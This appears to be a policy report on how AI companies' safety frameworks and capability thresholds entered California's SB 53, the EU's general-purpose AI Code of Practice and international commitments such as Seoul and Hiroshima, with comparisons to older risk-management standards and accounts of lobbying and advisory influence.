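A developer applying a capability threshold first measures what the model can do. OpenAI's compliance document has three tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model helps with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model lets small groups do much more, for instance by automating the discovery and use of important flaws. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The developer can test the model, decide which tier it has reached and check whether the safeguards are sufficient before anyone outside the company uses the model.

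With STPA, the developer would start from a loss, such as patients coming to harm because attackers have shut down a hospital's computers. It would then map the people and systems that could prevent this. The developer's staff can suspend accounts, the software's maker can issue a repair, and the hospital can install it. Mylius lists four ways in which any such action can be unsafe. For suspending an account, they might be:

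- Staff never suspend the attacker's account.
- Staff suspend the wrong account, and lock out a defender who is repairing the flaw.
- Staff suspend the attacker only after the model has supplied a working attack.
- Staff lift the suspension too soon, and the attacker returns.

The last step is to look for causes. Staff might act too late because the attacker has spread the work over 20 accounts, so that none looks suspicious, or because the alerts go to a team that doesn't work at weekends. The developer could respond by linking related accounts and having someone on duty at all hours. A test of the model's abilities would reveal neither weakness.

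But STPA wouldn't show whether the model can find serious flaws, so the developer would still need the test. It also has no built-in point at which a developer must hold a model back. Mylius therefore suggests using STPA alongside capability thresholds, to check what they miss. This may not take much work. In a pilot at Google on the reliability of its services, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

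The older standards would also have the developer estimate how often harm will occur. Suppose 1,000 attackers a year try to misuse the model, 2% get past its safeguards, and 5% of those cause a serious outage, for an average of one outage a year. If better safeguards let through only 0.5%, the rate falls to one every four years, although the model is just as capable. These figures are invented, and a real developer would struggle to find good ones. OpenAI makes such estimates for cyberattacks, but its published tiers don't include the numbers.

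### SaferAI's study of company frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has measured how far company frameworks are from the practice of older industries. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Siméon Campos and others, which combines AI companies' own methods with those of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, when a framework doesn't mention the subject, to 100%, and firm commitments ("we will") earn more than tentative ones ("we may consider").

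The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and the Emirati company G42 at 24%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best provision that any of the 12 had on each criterion, which suggests that companies could write much stronger frameworks using only existing provisions.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score with the best provisions of all 12 companies | Gap in percentage points |
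|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% | 11 |

The gap is largest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who can challenge them. Good provisions existed but were scattered across the industry. Only Anthropic described a role much like that of an executive risk officer, and only G42 had a dedicated risk committee of managers. OpenAI and Naver were the only companies with a clearly described board committee for these risks. Seven frameworks didn't mention internal audits of risk management.

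Even the best provisions for risk analysis fell well short. No company defined the maximum risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity. None set a firm numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as stopping 99% of attempts to bypass them. Almost none had a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

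Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. A company can also get credit for promises it doesn't keep. xAI, for example, promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Companies also got credit for having a rule regardless of its quality, so a company could gain points for a threshold it had set far too high. Scoring involved judgement, although two other researchers reviewed every score and SaferAI published its reasons for all 780.

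SaferAI disclosed that it had also helped to write G42's framework, and several of the researchers had helped to write the document that supplied the study's criteria. They call the criteria aspirational. A score of 18% means that the companies' documents contain little of what SaferAI would expect from an established high-risk industry, and it doesn't measure how safe the companies are. The researchers scored Anthropic's RSP of May 2025 because it was more comprehensive than the later compliance framework, so Anthropic's score doesn't apply to the document that California can enforce.

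### Did the companies simply come first?

Developers' terms prevailed in SB 53 even though the vocabulary of ISO 31000 and IEC 61508 came first. Both standards are much older than Anthropic's RSP of September 2023, and NIST's framework came out eight months before it. ISO/IEC 42001 appeared three months after the RSP, but still 21 months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53.

The companies were first only in writing policies for what a developer should do when a general-purpose model gained a particular dangerous ability. Being first mattered only because the older documents had left this question open. METR counted twelve companies with such policies by March 2025, so the drafters of the EU Code and SB 53 had many examples to work from.

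### Slow standards bodies

The slow pace of standards bodies helps explain why the question was still open. If that pace was decisive, lawmakers should have used company terms wherever standards hadn't caught up with frontier models. The record partly supports this. Ziosi and colleagues noted in a 2025 comparison that ISO reviews its standards every five years. Anthropic issued five versions of its RSP between February and July 2026. The comparison also found that AI risk standards predated general-purpose models and rarely mentioned safeguards such as misuse filters or staged releases.

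But a faster process wouldn't have been enough. ISO/IEC 42001 was ready in time, and a legislature could have required developers to follow it. That statute would still not have settled the hardest question, which risks are unacceptable, because the standard leaves that to the law. Company frameworks at least listed the dangerous abilities and attached a response to each.

### Defined uses and known failure rates

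Another possibility is that the older methods don't work on frontier models. Engineers know what an airliner is for and have decades of records on how its parts fail. A frontier model has no single purpose, and many of its safeguards are too new to have a track record. If this explanation is right, only the methods that need a defined use or failure rates should have been dropped.

Safety engineering's numerical methods did not prevail in California or the EU Code, neither of which sets a risk limit like aviation's one in a billion. The low scores SaferAI gave for risk analysis suggest that nobody yet knows how to justify such a limit. Stelling and colleagues think this part of risk management may need methods that don't exist yet.

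The prediction fails for STPA, which doesn't need failure rates. The *STPA Primer* explains that the method is based on systems theory instead of reliability theory, and can identify accidents in which no component fails. It can also handle complex systems. Leveson (2003) applied it to a public water system, including the organisations that run it. Yet Mylius found that AI companies described workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic way of identifying hazards.

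Governance is an even clearer exception. A company can appoint a risk officer or set up an audit team without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, and banks and nuclear operators have long had such officers and teams. Most AI companies hadn't included these in their frameworks, and SB 53 doesn't require them.

A weaker version of the argument is still plausible. STPA requires a map of who controls what, and a developer often can't draw one for its customers' products. But it can draw one for its own offices, because it knows how its staff use a model. SB 53 covers internal use but doesn't require this kind of analysis.

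### Data that only developers had

Legislators may also have relied on developers because they lacked the information to do otherwise. If so, we would expect them to have left to developers whatever depended on test results and written the rest themselves. SB 53 roughly fits this pattern, since the legislature defined catastrophe in terms of deaths and dollar damage but let each company choose its own capability thresholds.

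Outside evaluators had limited information. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers who share more usually do so under private contracts and can heavily influence what the evaluators test and publish.

But regulators often know less than the companies they oversee. Aviation authorities know less about aircraft designs than manufacturers do, yet they still set limits and demand evidence. California could have required access to test data, as the EU Code does in part through its confidential reports. Outsiders, including METR and academic researchers, also supplied much of the vocabulary. Regulators' lack of data is therefore a better explanation for why companies set the thresholds than for why the law uses thresholds at all.

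### Duties that firms already performed

If companies accept duties they already perform and resist new ones, the surviving parts of a bill should look like current practice. California's SB 53 fits this well, since published frameworks and system cards stayed in while yearly audits and larger penalties were removed. SaferAI's study found that risk officers, risk committees and internal audits were rare in company frameworks, and on these matters SB 53 requires only that a developer describe how it organises itself.

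This explanation is about duties more than words, so it doesn't always predict that terms invented by AI companies will prevail. OpenAI says its security programme follows ISO 27001, an older standard for protecting information. OpenAI would presumably have put up little resistance to a law requiring ISO 27001, even though no AI company wrote the standard.

Industry acceptance made a duty more likely to pass, but it wasn't always necessary or sufficient. Most company frameworks set conditions for halting a release, but California left out a duty to stop. Companies may be much less willing to accept a familiar promise once a court can enforce it. Illinois required yearly outside audits, although SaferAI found that only G42 and Anthropic had firmly promised regular outside reviews of whether they followed their frameworks.

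There are too few laws to separate these causes cleanly, and several of the causes would have led to the same outcome. The best explanation is that company frameworks gave specific answers about frontier models that the standards hadn't supplied, and that turning those frameworks into law required little that the leading companies weren't already doing. STPA and better governance were available, but they would have required more new work.

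### Where the two vocabularies mixed

Developers' terms did not prevail everywhere. SB 53 requires developers to address national and international standards in their frameworks, and Goodwin notes that the Department of Technology's yearly advice on definitions must also reflect such standards. Future standards could influence both the frameworks and the advice. But a developer could probably comply by explaining that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and used only part of it.

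The EU Code borrows more from safety engineering. Its text, published in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, commits signatories to set "systemic risk acceptance criteria", decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and use safeguards to keep them acceptable. This closely follows the sequence in ISO 31000. At least one of the drafting leaders knew both fields, since the European Commission lists Marta Ziosi, lead author of the 2025 comparison, as a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups. The Code's Model Report, which includes an argument for release, also serves much the same purpose as a safety case.

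Companies have since adopted these terms from the Code. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an early version of its template for developers, has headings for risk identification, risk analysis and "risk acceptance determination". OpenAI's compliance document repeatedly uses "residual risk", the standard term for the danger that remains after safeguards. OpenAI cites ISO 42001 and NIST's framework as influences alongside METR's proposal.

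In California, developers' terms prevailed in the main duties, though companies must also discuss standards. In Europe, much of the procedure came from risk management, but signatories to the EU Code must still define their risk tiers by what a model can do. Developers must therefore answer the older question of whether a risk is acceptable largely with their own measure of danger.

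## Research institutes and advocacy groups between companies and legislators

No AI company sponsored SB 53, and independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice. Company ideas reached both texts largely through nonprofits, universities and think tanks, whose staff had time and technical knowledge that legislators often lacked. Several people who commented on the draft report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models doubted that the state had enough expertise to regulate AI.

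### How an idea reaches a bill

The safety framework has the best-documented route into law. The nonprofit METR proposed the idea as a model policy, and Anthropic tried it out in 2023. Sixteen companies then promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. California's working group suggested that these frameworks "may offer a pathway for industry consensus" on which risks to track, and SB 53 then made them compulsory for large developers. Company practice let legislators present the idea as something the leading developers already did.

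In joint papers, company staff and outside researchers agree on the wording before any official sees it. The 2023 paper that defined frontier models was a joint paper, and some of its wording appeared in a presidential order three months later.

Through secondments, outside organisations place people in government offices, often at their own expense. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, has placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies with money from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. These placements were in the federal government, so they explain little about state laws.

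### METR, GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum

METR is funded by donations. Its policy has been not to take payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Companies can still pressure METR by threatening to withhold access, without which it could do much less.

GovAI began at Oxford University and relies mainly on philanthropic grants, including from Open Philanthropy. Its founder, Allan Dafoe, left for Google DeepMind. GovAI's influence comes mostly from its researchers' work on other organisations' projects. Markus Anderljung, for example, was a lead author of the 2023 paper, reviewed the draft of California's expert report and served as a vice-chair for the EU code. When GovAI's researchers write with company staff, the main safeguard is that the paper discloses everyone's employer, which lets readers allow for possible bias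 but doesn't show them which sentences the company's staff argued for.

The Frontier Model Forum is openly an industry body, funded by its member companies. It publishes technical reports on how to write and apply safety frameworks. Anthropic says it has used the Forum to share safety research and document its tests alongside other developers. SB 53 may make this work more important, because it requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" without specifying who decides what the consensus is. The Forum is an obvious candidate for that role because it represents the largest developers.

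The three organisations influenced the ideas behind SB 53 but left the campaigning to others. None is listed as a registered supporter or opponent in the September 2025 analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### The California Report

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, to advise on what should replace it. The final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published on 17 June 2025, had 23 authors, all from those three institutions. Anthropic later described the group as "academics and industry experts", but none of the authors listed a company affiliation.

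The 24 outside reviewers of the draft did not all share the companies' view of risk. They included Arvind Narayanan, one of the two Princeton researchers who argued that safety is not a property of a model. More than 60 people and organisations then sent comments, and academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them.

The working group looked at tobacco and oil companies that had known about the harm their products caused and kept important findings from the public. It also described pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as cases where regulation had made people safer without ruining an industry. Some commenters thought the comparison with tobacco and oil was unfair because AI companies publish safety reports voluntarily. The group kept the comparison but wrote that it was not suggesting AI companies had the same motives.

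The group took its evidence of secrecy from the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers scored an average of 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing their models' effects on society. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, who co-wrote the report, had also helped produce the index. The group relied heavily on the companies for evidence of danger, just as California borrowed their terms. The group cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and Google's statement that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks.

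The group called its approach "trust but verify". It argued that the state should use developers' expertise, because they know most about their models, but that outsiders should be able to check their claims. In its report, the group therefore recommended third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting alongside public disclosure. It took no position on any particular bill.

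The report was also deliberately narrow. The group understood Newsom's request to be mainly about frontier models, so it left out AI's effects on work, the environmental effects of data centres and many forms of misuse. SB 1047 had been similarly narrow, so some of the omissions in SB 53 predate the report, and the experts had little chance to correct them within the task they had accepted.

### What SB 53 kept from the report

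Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, had introduced SB 53 early in 2025 as a shorter bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. After the report came out, the bill grew to cover frameworks, transparency and incidents. The Assembly committee wrote that it drew on SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the report. The table compares the report's main recommendations with the final act.

| The California Report | SB 53 as enacted |
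|---|---|
| Improve disclosure about data sources, safety, security, testing before release and effects on society | Covers safety, security and testing, but not data sources or general effects on society |
| Encourage independent evaluation and protect researchers who carry it out | Developers describe their use of outside evaluators; researchers get no legal protection |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report risks that break no law | Protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the act |
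| Require incident reports from developers and accept voluntary ones from users | Does both |
| Don't use training compute alone, and avoid generic measures of company size | Uses compute, with heavier duties above a revenue threshold |
| Make it possible to change both the thresholds and what they measure | A state department advises, but only the legislature can make the change |

SB 53's omission of data sources is consistent with the view that the law mostly requires what leading developers already publish. Legislators may simply have left them out because California had passed a separate law on training data in 2024, although the working group considered that law insufficient.

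SB 53's revenue threshold conflicts with one part of the working group's advice but fits another. The group warned that thresholds based on company size could exclude small developers of powerful models, and gave DeepSeek as an example. It also accepted that a threshold based on staff or revenue could be appropriate if the aim was to protect start-ups, which was one of SB 53's aims.

SB 53 solved a problem with whistleblower protection that the report had pointed out. A company that released a model in breach of its own safety policy might not have broken any law, so an employee who reported it might have had no protection. The act makes such a breach a violation for large developers and protects the employees it covers when they report it. The report had also discussed protecting contractors, who often test models, but legislators removed contractors from the bill.

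The Assembly committee acknowledged that the audit requirement legislators deleted had matched the experts' emphasis on independent evaluation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group wanted stronger rules, but its description is largely accurate because developers write their own reports to the state.

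### The bill's sponsors, supporters and opponents

In California, a bill's author is a legislator, and its sponsor is usually an outside group that proposes the bill, helps draft it and finds support. SB 53 had three sponsors: Encode Justice, a youth-led group; the Secure AI Project, which works on severe risks from AI; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action had earlier sponsored SB 1047, a much stricter bill. Public records don't show which clauses of SB 53 each sponsor wrote.

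The committee lists more than 50 supporters, including unions, parents' groups, privacy campaigners, AI safety organisations and the University of California. Anthropic is the only major AI developer on the list. Five business groups opposed the bill, among them the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Four more, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed it unless legislators amended it. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the rewrite of 5 September.

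Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three days after that rewrite. It praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, but also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules. Legislators had recently weakened the bill on both points. In their letter to the committee, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association welcomed the change in how much detail frameworks had to include. They wanted further concessions, including 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and objected to sending risk summaries to the state every three months.

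Both sides quoted the California Report, which was broad enough to support almost opposite requests. Anthropic cited "trust but verify", while the trade groups cited the warning about small developers and argued that the bill should focus on a model's risk, regardless of the developer's size.

Anthropic's position served its commercial interests in one respect. It already published a framework and system cards, so complying with the law would cost it little, and rivals could no longer save money by publishing less. That doesn't make its stated reasons insincere. Anthropic also asked for more detail and for regulators with more power, which went beyond what a company would need to make its existing practice law.

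### Drafting the European code

In the EU, independent experts led the drafting of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI), rather than a legislator and sponsors. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, appointed 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups with about 1,000 participants. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical risk mitigation. Three members of the European Parliament had questioned the timing of the appointments and the leaders' international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

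The experts published a first draft on 14 November 2024, a second on 19 December and a third in March 2025. After each, participants could comment in meetings or in writing. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, 2025) presented the chairs as an independent group trying to share its thinking as early as possible. The final version came out on 10 July, more than two months after the 2 May deadline. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and a board of member states then confirmed that the code was adequate.

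Much of the argument was about which risks developers would have to assess. The second draft separated systemic risks, which signatories had to deal with, from "additional risks" they only had to consider. In the third draft, the chairs moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the compulsory list to the optional one, and discrimination is not among the final code's four named risks. The chairs also softened the copyright rules in the third draft, for instance by replacing a duty to check the copyright status of datasets bought from others with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information.

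### Complaints about access and influence

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, blamed lobbying for these changes. The Commission had invited model developers to special workshops with the chairs, and 15 of the invited companies, nearly half, were American. Other participants could not unmute themselves or use a chat, and mostly had to submit questions through an online platform, where people voted on them. According to the groups' sources, these participants also did not receive minutes of the developers' workshops. Civil society organisations got one workshop of their own, after the third draft.

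Google made the opposite complaint to the Commission, saying that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. This was true of the plenary meetings, but time with the people drafting the text matters more than the number of participants. An analyst at the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a compromise, because the AI Act had not required the Commission to include civil society.

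The Commission rejected the criticism. A spokesperson quoted in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had taken part "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to accept, because the Commission had openly announced separate workshops for developers, explaining that they were the code's main addressees (European Commission, *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers*, 2024). That was a reasonable argument for consulting them separately, since they knew which tests were practical, but the workshops were still an additional channel.

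Critics inside and outside the EU's institutions also objected to the code's drafts or to how they were written. ANSA reported in *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) that members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act expressed "grave concern" that the drafts were diluting it. The European Writers' Council called the procedure flawed and favourable to industry in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025), Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

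The strongest evidence of company influence concerns discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained lobbying papers in which Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that assessing discrimination risks become optional, and the third draft then made it optional. The matching words show that the companies coordinated. Lobbying is a plausible explanation for the change, but it isn't proven, since the chairs received many other comments. The companies did not get everything they wanted, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the final code.

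The Commission hired Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies to help its staff with the drafting. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) describes a separate complaint to the European Ombudsman about Wavestone and Intellera. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services. An expert on conflicts of interest told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict. According to the campaigners' sources, the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. Such summaries can affect which objections a busy chair notices.

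Changing one clause is hard now that the code is finished. In a case before the European Ombudsman, a member of the European Parliament complained that the code seemed to exempt developers from a duty to record energy use. The Commission answered that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate.

### Careers and overlapping roles

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing SB 53, *Trust but Verify*, documents career moves unusually clearly. Five of its 13 authors have changed jobs since they began the work. Cuéllar moved to Anthropic, and Michael Chen moved to the California agency that receives incident reports. The notes show that Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins are now at Coefficient Giving and Ziosi is at the Ada Lovelace Institute, another research organisation. Dean Ball, an adviser, moved to OpenAI.

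These moves within a small group of specialists don't show that anyone softened a recommendation to win a job. Showing that would take other evidence, such as discussions about a job during the writing or a draft that changed after them. The sample is also tiny and isn't compared with other fields where regulators need rare technical skills.

Movement within this group can help the state. Chen now works for an agency that has to judge whether a developer's account of an incident is credible, and someone who has studied frontier AI should be better at that than a generalist. But there is a risk that officials and developers will come to share assumptions about what counts as a serious incident, even if nobody has a financial conflict of interest.

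Overlapping roles during drafting are better evidence of how ideas spread than later job moves. Four of the EU code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs also worked on the California Report. Bommasani was one of the report's two lead writers, Anka Reuel was an author, and Anderljung and Bengio reviewed the draft. Both projects ran from autumn 2024 to summer 2025. Where California and the EU arrived at similar ideas, they therefore did so partly because some of the same people were advising both.

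Funding also connects the groups. Coefficient Giving has funded GovAI and much other work on AI safety, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. A funder can influence which questions a field studies without dictating the conclusions. A great deal of this money has gone to work on severe risks from frontier models.

### Whose interests did they serve?

The public positions of these institutes and advocacy groups don't fit well with some critics' view that they are a front for AI companies. Two of SB 53's sponsors had also sponsored SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. Trade groups then fought parts of SB 53 that its sponsors supported. The California experts recommended disclosures and independent checks that went well beyond company practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the act for being too weak.

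Even a nominally independent group can have industry ties. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by large technology companies, took part in all four of the EU's working groups, according to its own *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. Its participation could bring useful experience into the drafting, but counting it as an opponent of industry would be a mistake.

A narrower and more convincing criticism is that many of the institutes shared the leading developers' view that the most important dangers were weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that testing a model's capabilities was the way to find them. An institute could hold this view sincerely and argue for strict rules, but still pass on the companies' blind spots. Some institutes had developed the ideas first, as METR did with safety frameworks, so the influence ran in both directions.

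The business groups that opposed SB 53 had more effect on how much the law demands. Legislators made most of their late cuts to meet opponents' concerns, but they kept the concepts of the frontier model, the capability threshold and the safety framework. Support from many other groups did little to widen the bill. Unions received three of the 14 seats on the body that will plan California's public computing cluster, but the act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes job losses.

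## Adoption in Britain, South Korea, China and international texts

The British government took up the idea of safety frameworks within two months of Anthropic publishing the first one. It never wrote the idea into law, but spread it to companies and governments elsewhere through a series of summits. South Korea, which co-hosted the second summit, now has an AI law, and Chinese researchers and officials have written several texts that use some of the same terms.

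### Britain

In September 2023, Britain's Technology Secretary asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. They did so on 27 October. The same day, the government released a guide for readers of those policies, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which describes nine practices. Many leading companies had already promised six of them that July, including testing their models and protecting the weights. The government added two others, on monitoring misuse and checking training data.

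The remaining practice was "responsible capability scaling", which resembles Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in name and content, including preparations to pause if the promised safeguards aren't ready. The UK government was open about the borrowing. Its press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, describes the practice as one several companies were "already putting into action".

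British officials changed the idea. Anthropic's thresholds described what a model could do, whereas Britain's "risk thresholds" described how much danger would be unacceptable, for instance from cyberattacks or fraud. Companies were to link each threshold to signs specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. The guide suggests that companies might accept a risk only once it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a test from British workplace safety law. It also suggests that they tell the government when a model meets a threshold and again before releasing it, which SB 53 does not require.

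None of this was binding, and the government wrote that it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". The British request may still have helped spread the practice, since OpenAI published its framework three months later, in December.

At the summit, governments including the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration. Bengio and colleagues quote its central claim that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". The declaration listed misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks among these risks, and also recognised AI's wider effects on human rights, fairness and privacy. It encouraged developers to be open about how they would measure and limit harmful capabilities, but did not require this.

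For a while, Britain seemed likely to pass an AI statute. In July 2024, Keir Starmer's new government used the King's Speech, which announces planned laws, to promise that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, according to *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* by Deniston, Edwards and Bond. Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* reports rumours that the previous government had been preparing to make companies' voluntary safety assessments compulsory. But the 2024 briefing notes listed no AI bill, and neither did the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026). DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) says the government chose to put AI rules into laws on particular sectors. One bill would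 let businesses test new products, including AI, in controlled "sandboxes".

### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs, which the table compares with the duties that SB 53 later placed on large developers.

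| Paragraph | What the companies promised | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training, considering the setting as well as the model | Describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risk |
| II | Set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without safeguards, take advice from trusted bodies such as governments, and explain the choice with examples | Describe how the developer sets thresholds |
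| III | Explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights | Describe safeguards and the security of unreleased weights |
| IV | Continue only if the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds and, in the extreme, don't develop or release the model at all | Nothing, unless the developer's own framework promises it |
| V | Keep improving these methods and take account of best practice and international standards | Describe how the framework incorporates standards and best practice |
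| VI | Keep to paragraphs I–V and assign people and resources to the work | Follow the framework and describe how the company organises the work |
| VII | Report publicly, except where this would add risk or reveal too much commercial information, and tell governments or other trusted bodies more | Publish the framework, with redactions, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
| VIII | Explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it | Describe how outsiders help to assess risks and safeguards |

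Seven of the eight paragraphs have at least a partial counterpart in California. The exception is the fourth, the promise to stop.

The commitments could spread Anthropic's approach because they were less specific than Anthropic's policy, so companies with very different methods could sign them. They don't mention AI Safety Levels or any particular danger. A company may base its thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, the setting in which the model is used or other factors, as long as someone can tell when a model has crossed one.

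Much of the commitments' wording came through Britain. They define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose "models or systems" that match or exceed the most advanced models. Britain's guide has almost the same sentence, without "or systems". The commitments also include a separate list of existing good practices, such as protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated images. This list closely repeats what companies had promised at the White House in July 2023.

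The companies also left themselves room to change course by stating that their approaches to the eight paragraphs "may evolve in the future", as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. In 2026, Anthropic removed its implied promise to pause. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV, but the company explained the change publicly, which is all the clause on changes requires. SB 53 treats changes to a framework in much the same way.

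Governments also made commitments in Seoul. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' statement, published in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Twenty-seven countries and the EU declared that they intended to define thresholds for severe risks. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, wanted international agreement on such "red lines", according to Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). But Bengio and colleagues found that, by early 2026, there was still no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before it released a model.

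There was already reason to doubt voluntary promises. According to Computer Weekly, four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access.

### How many companies published a framework

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20 signatories. The UK government last added names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025. The late 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what each signatory had done.

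| | Original 16 | Later four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a framework for severe risks | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Published something narrower | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Published neither | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The two companies in the middle row are IBM, which summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices. The six in the last row are Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and three Chinese companies, Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax. So no Chinese signatory had kept the central promise. The commitments apply only to frontier models, and some of the six could argue that they had none. Mistral has also signed the EU code, so it may have an unpublished framework that it has shared only with regulators.

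The deadline seems to have had an effect. In a November 2025 update to their report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled that year, to at least 12. If the total was exactly 12, at most five companies had one when the year began. METR had counted all 12 by March, so most of the increase came within a few weeks of the French summit. This timing is better evidence of influence than a resemblance between documents, although some of these companies were also preparing for the EU's rules.

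The companies' published frameworks varied a good deal. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta would stop developing a model at its "critical" level, and xAI based its thresholds on scores in public tests. Cohere graded harms by likelihood and severity in context, and included discrimination and insecure code arising from ordinary use. The Seoul commitments allowed all of these approaches. More than two years after the Seoul summit, the Future of Life Institute found that even the fuller frameworks from leading developers sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

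### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 began its Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Developers who follow the code are expected to report their systems' capabilities, limitations and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The same phrase appears in the White House promises and the Seoul commitments, and three drafting groups are unlikely to have chosen it independently.

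A reporting scheme based on the code began on 7 February 2025, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Organisations answer questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD, an intergovernmental body, publishes the answers. These serve a similar purpose to the transparency report under California's SB 53, but they describe an organisation's general practices, whereas California's report describes one model.

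The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports that April. In May 2026, OECD (2026) launched a simpler version with separate questions for companies that build models, build applications or only use AI. By 19 November 2026, the OECD had listed 60 reports, 35 of them published since the start of October. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had each reported twice. The list also included the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school in South Korea, but no Chinese organisation. Mistral, which had pledged to report in May, was not yet listed.

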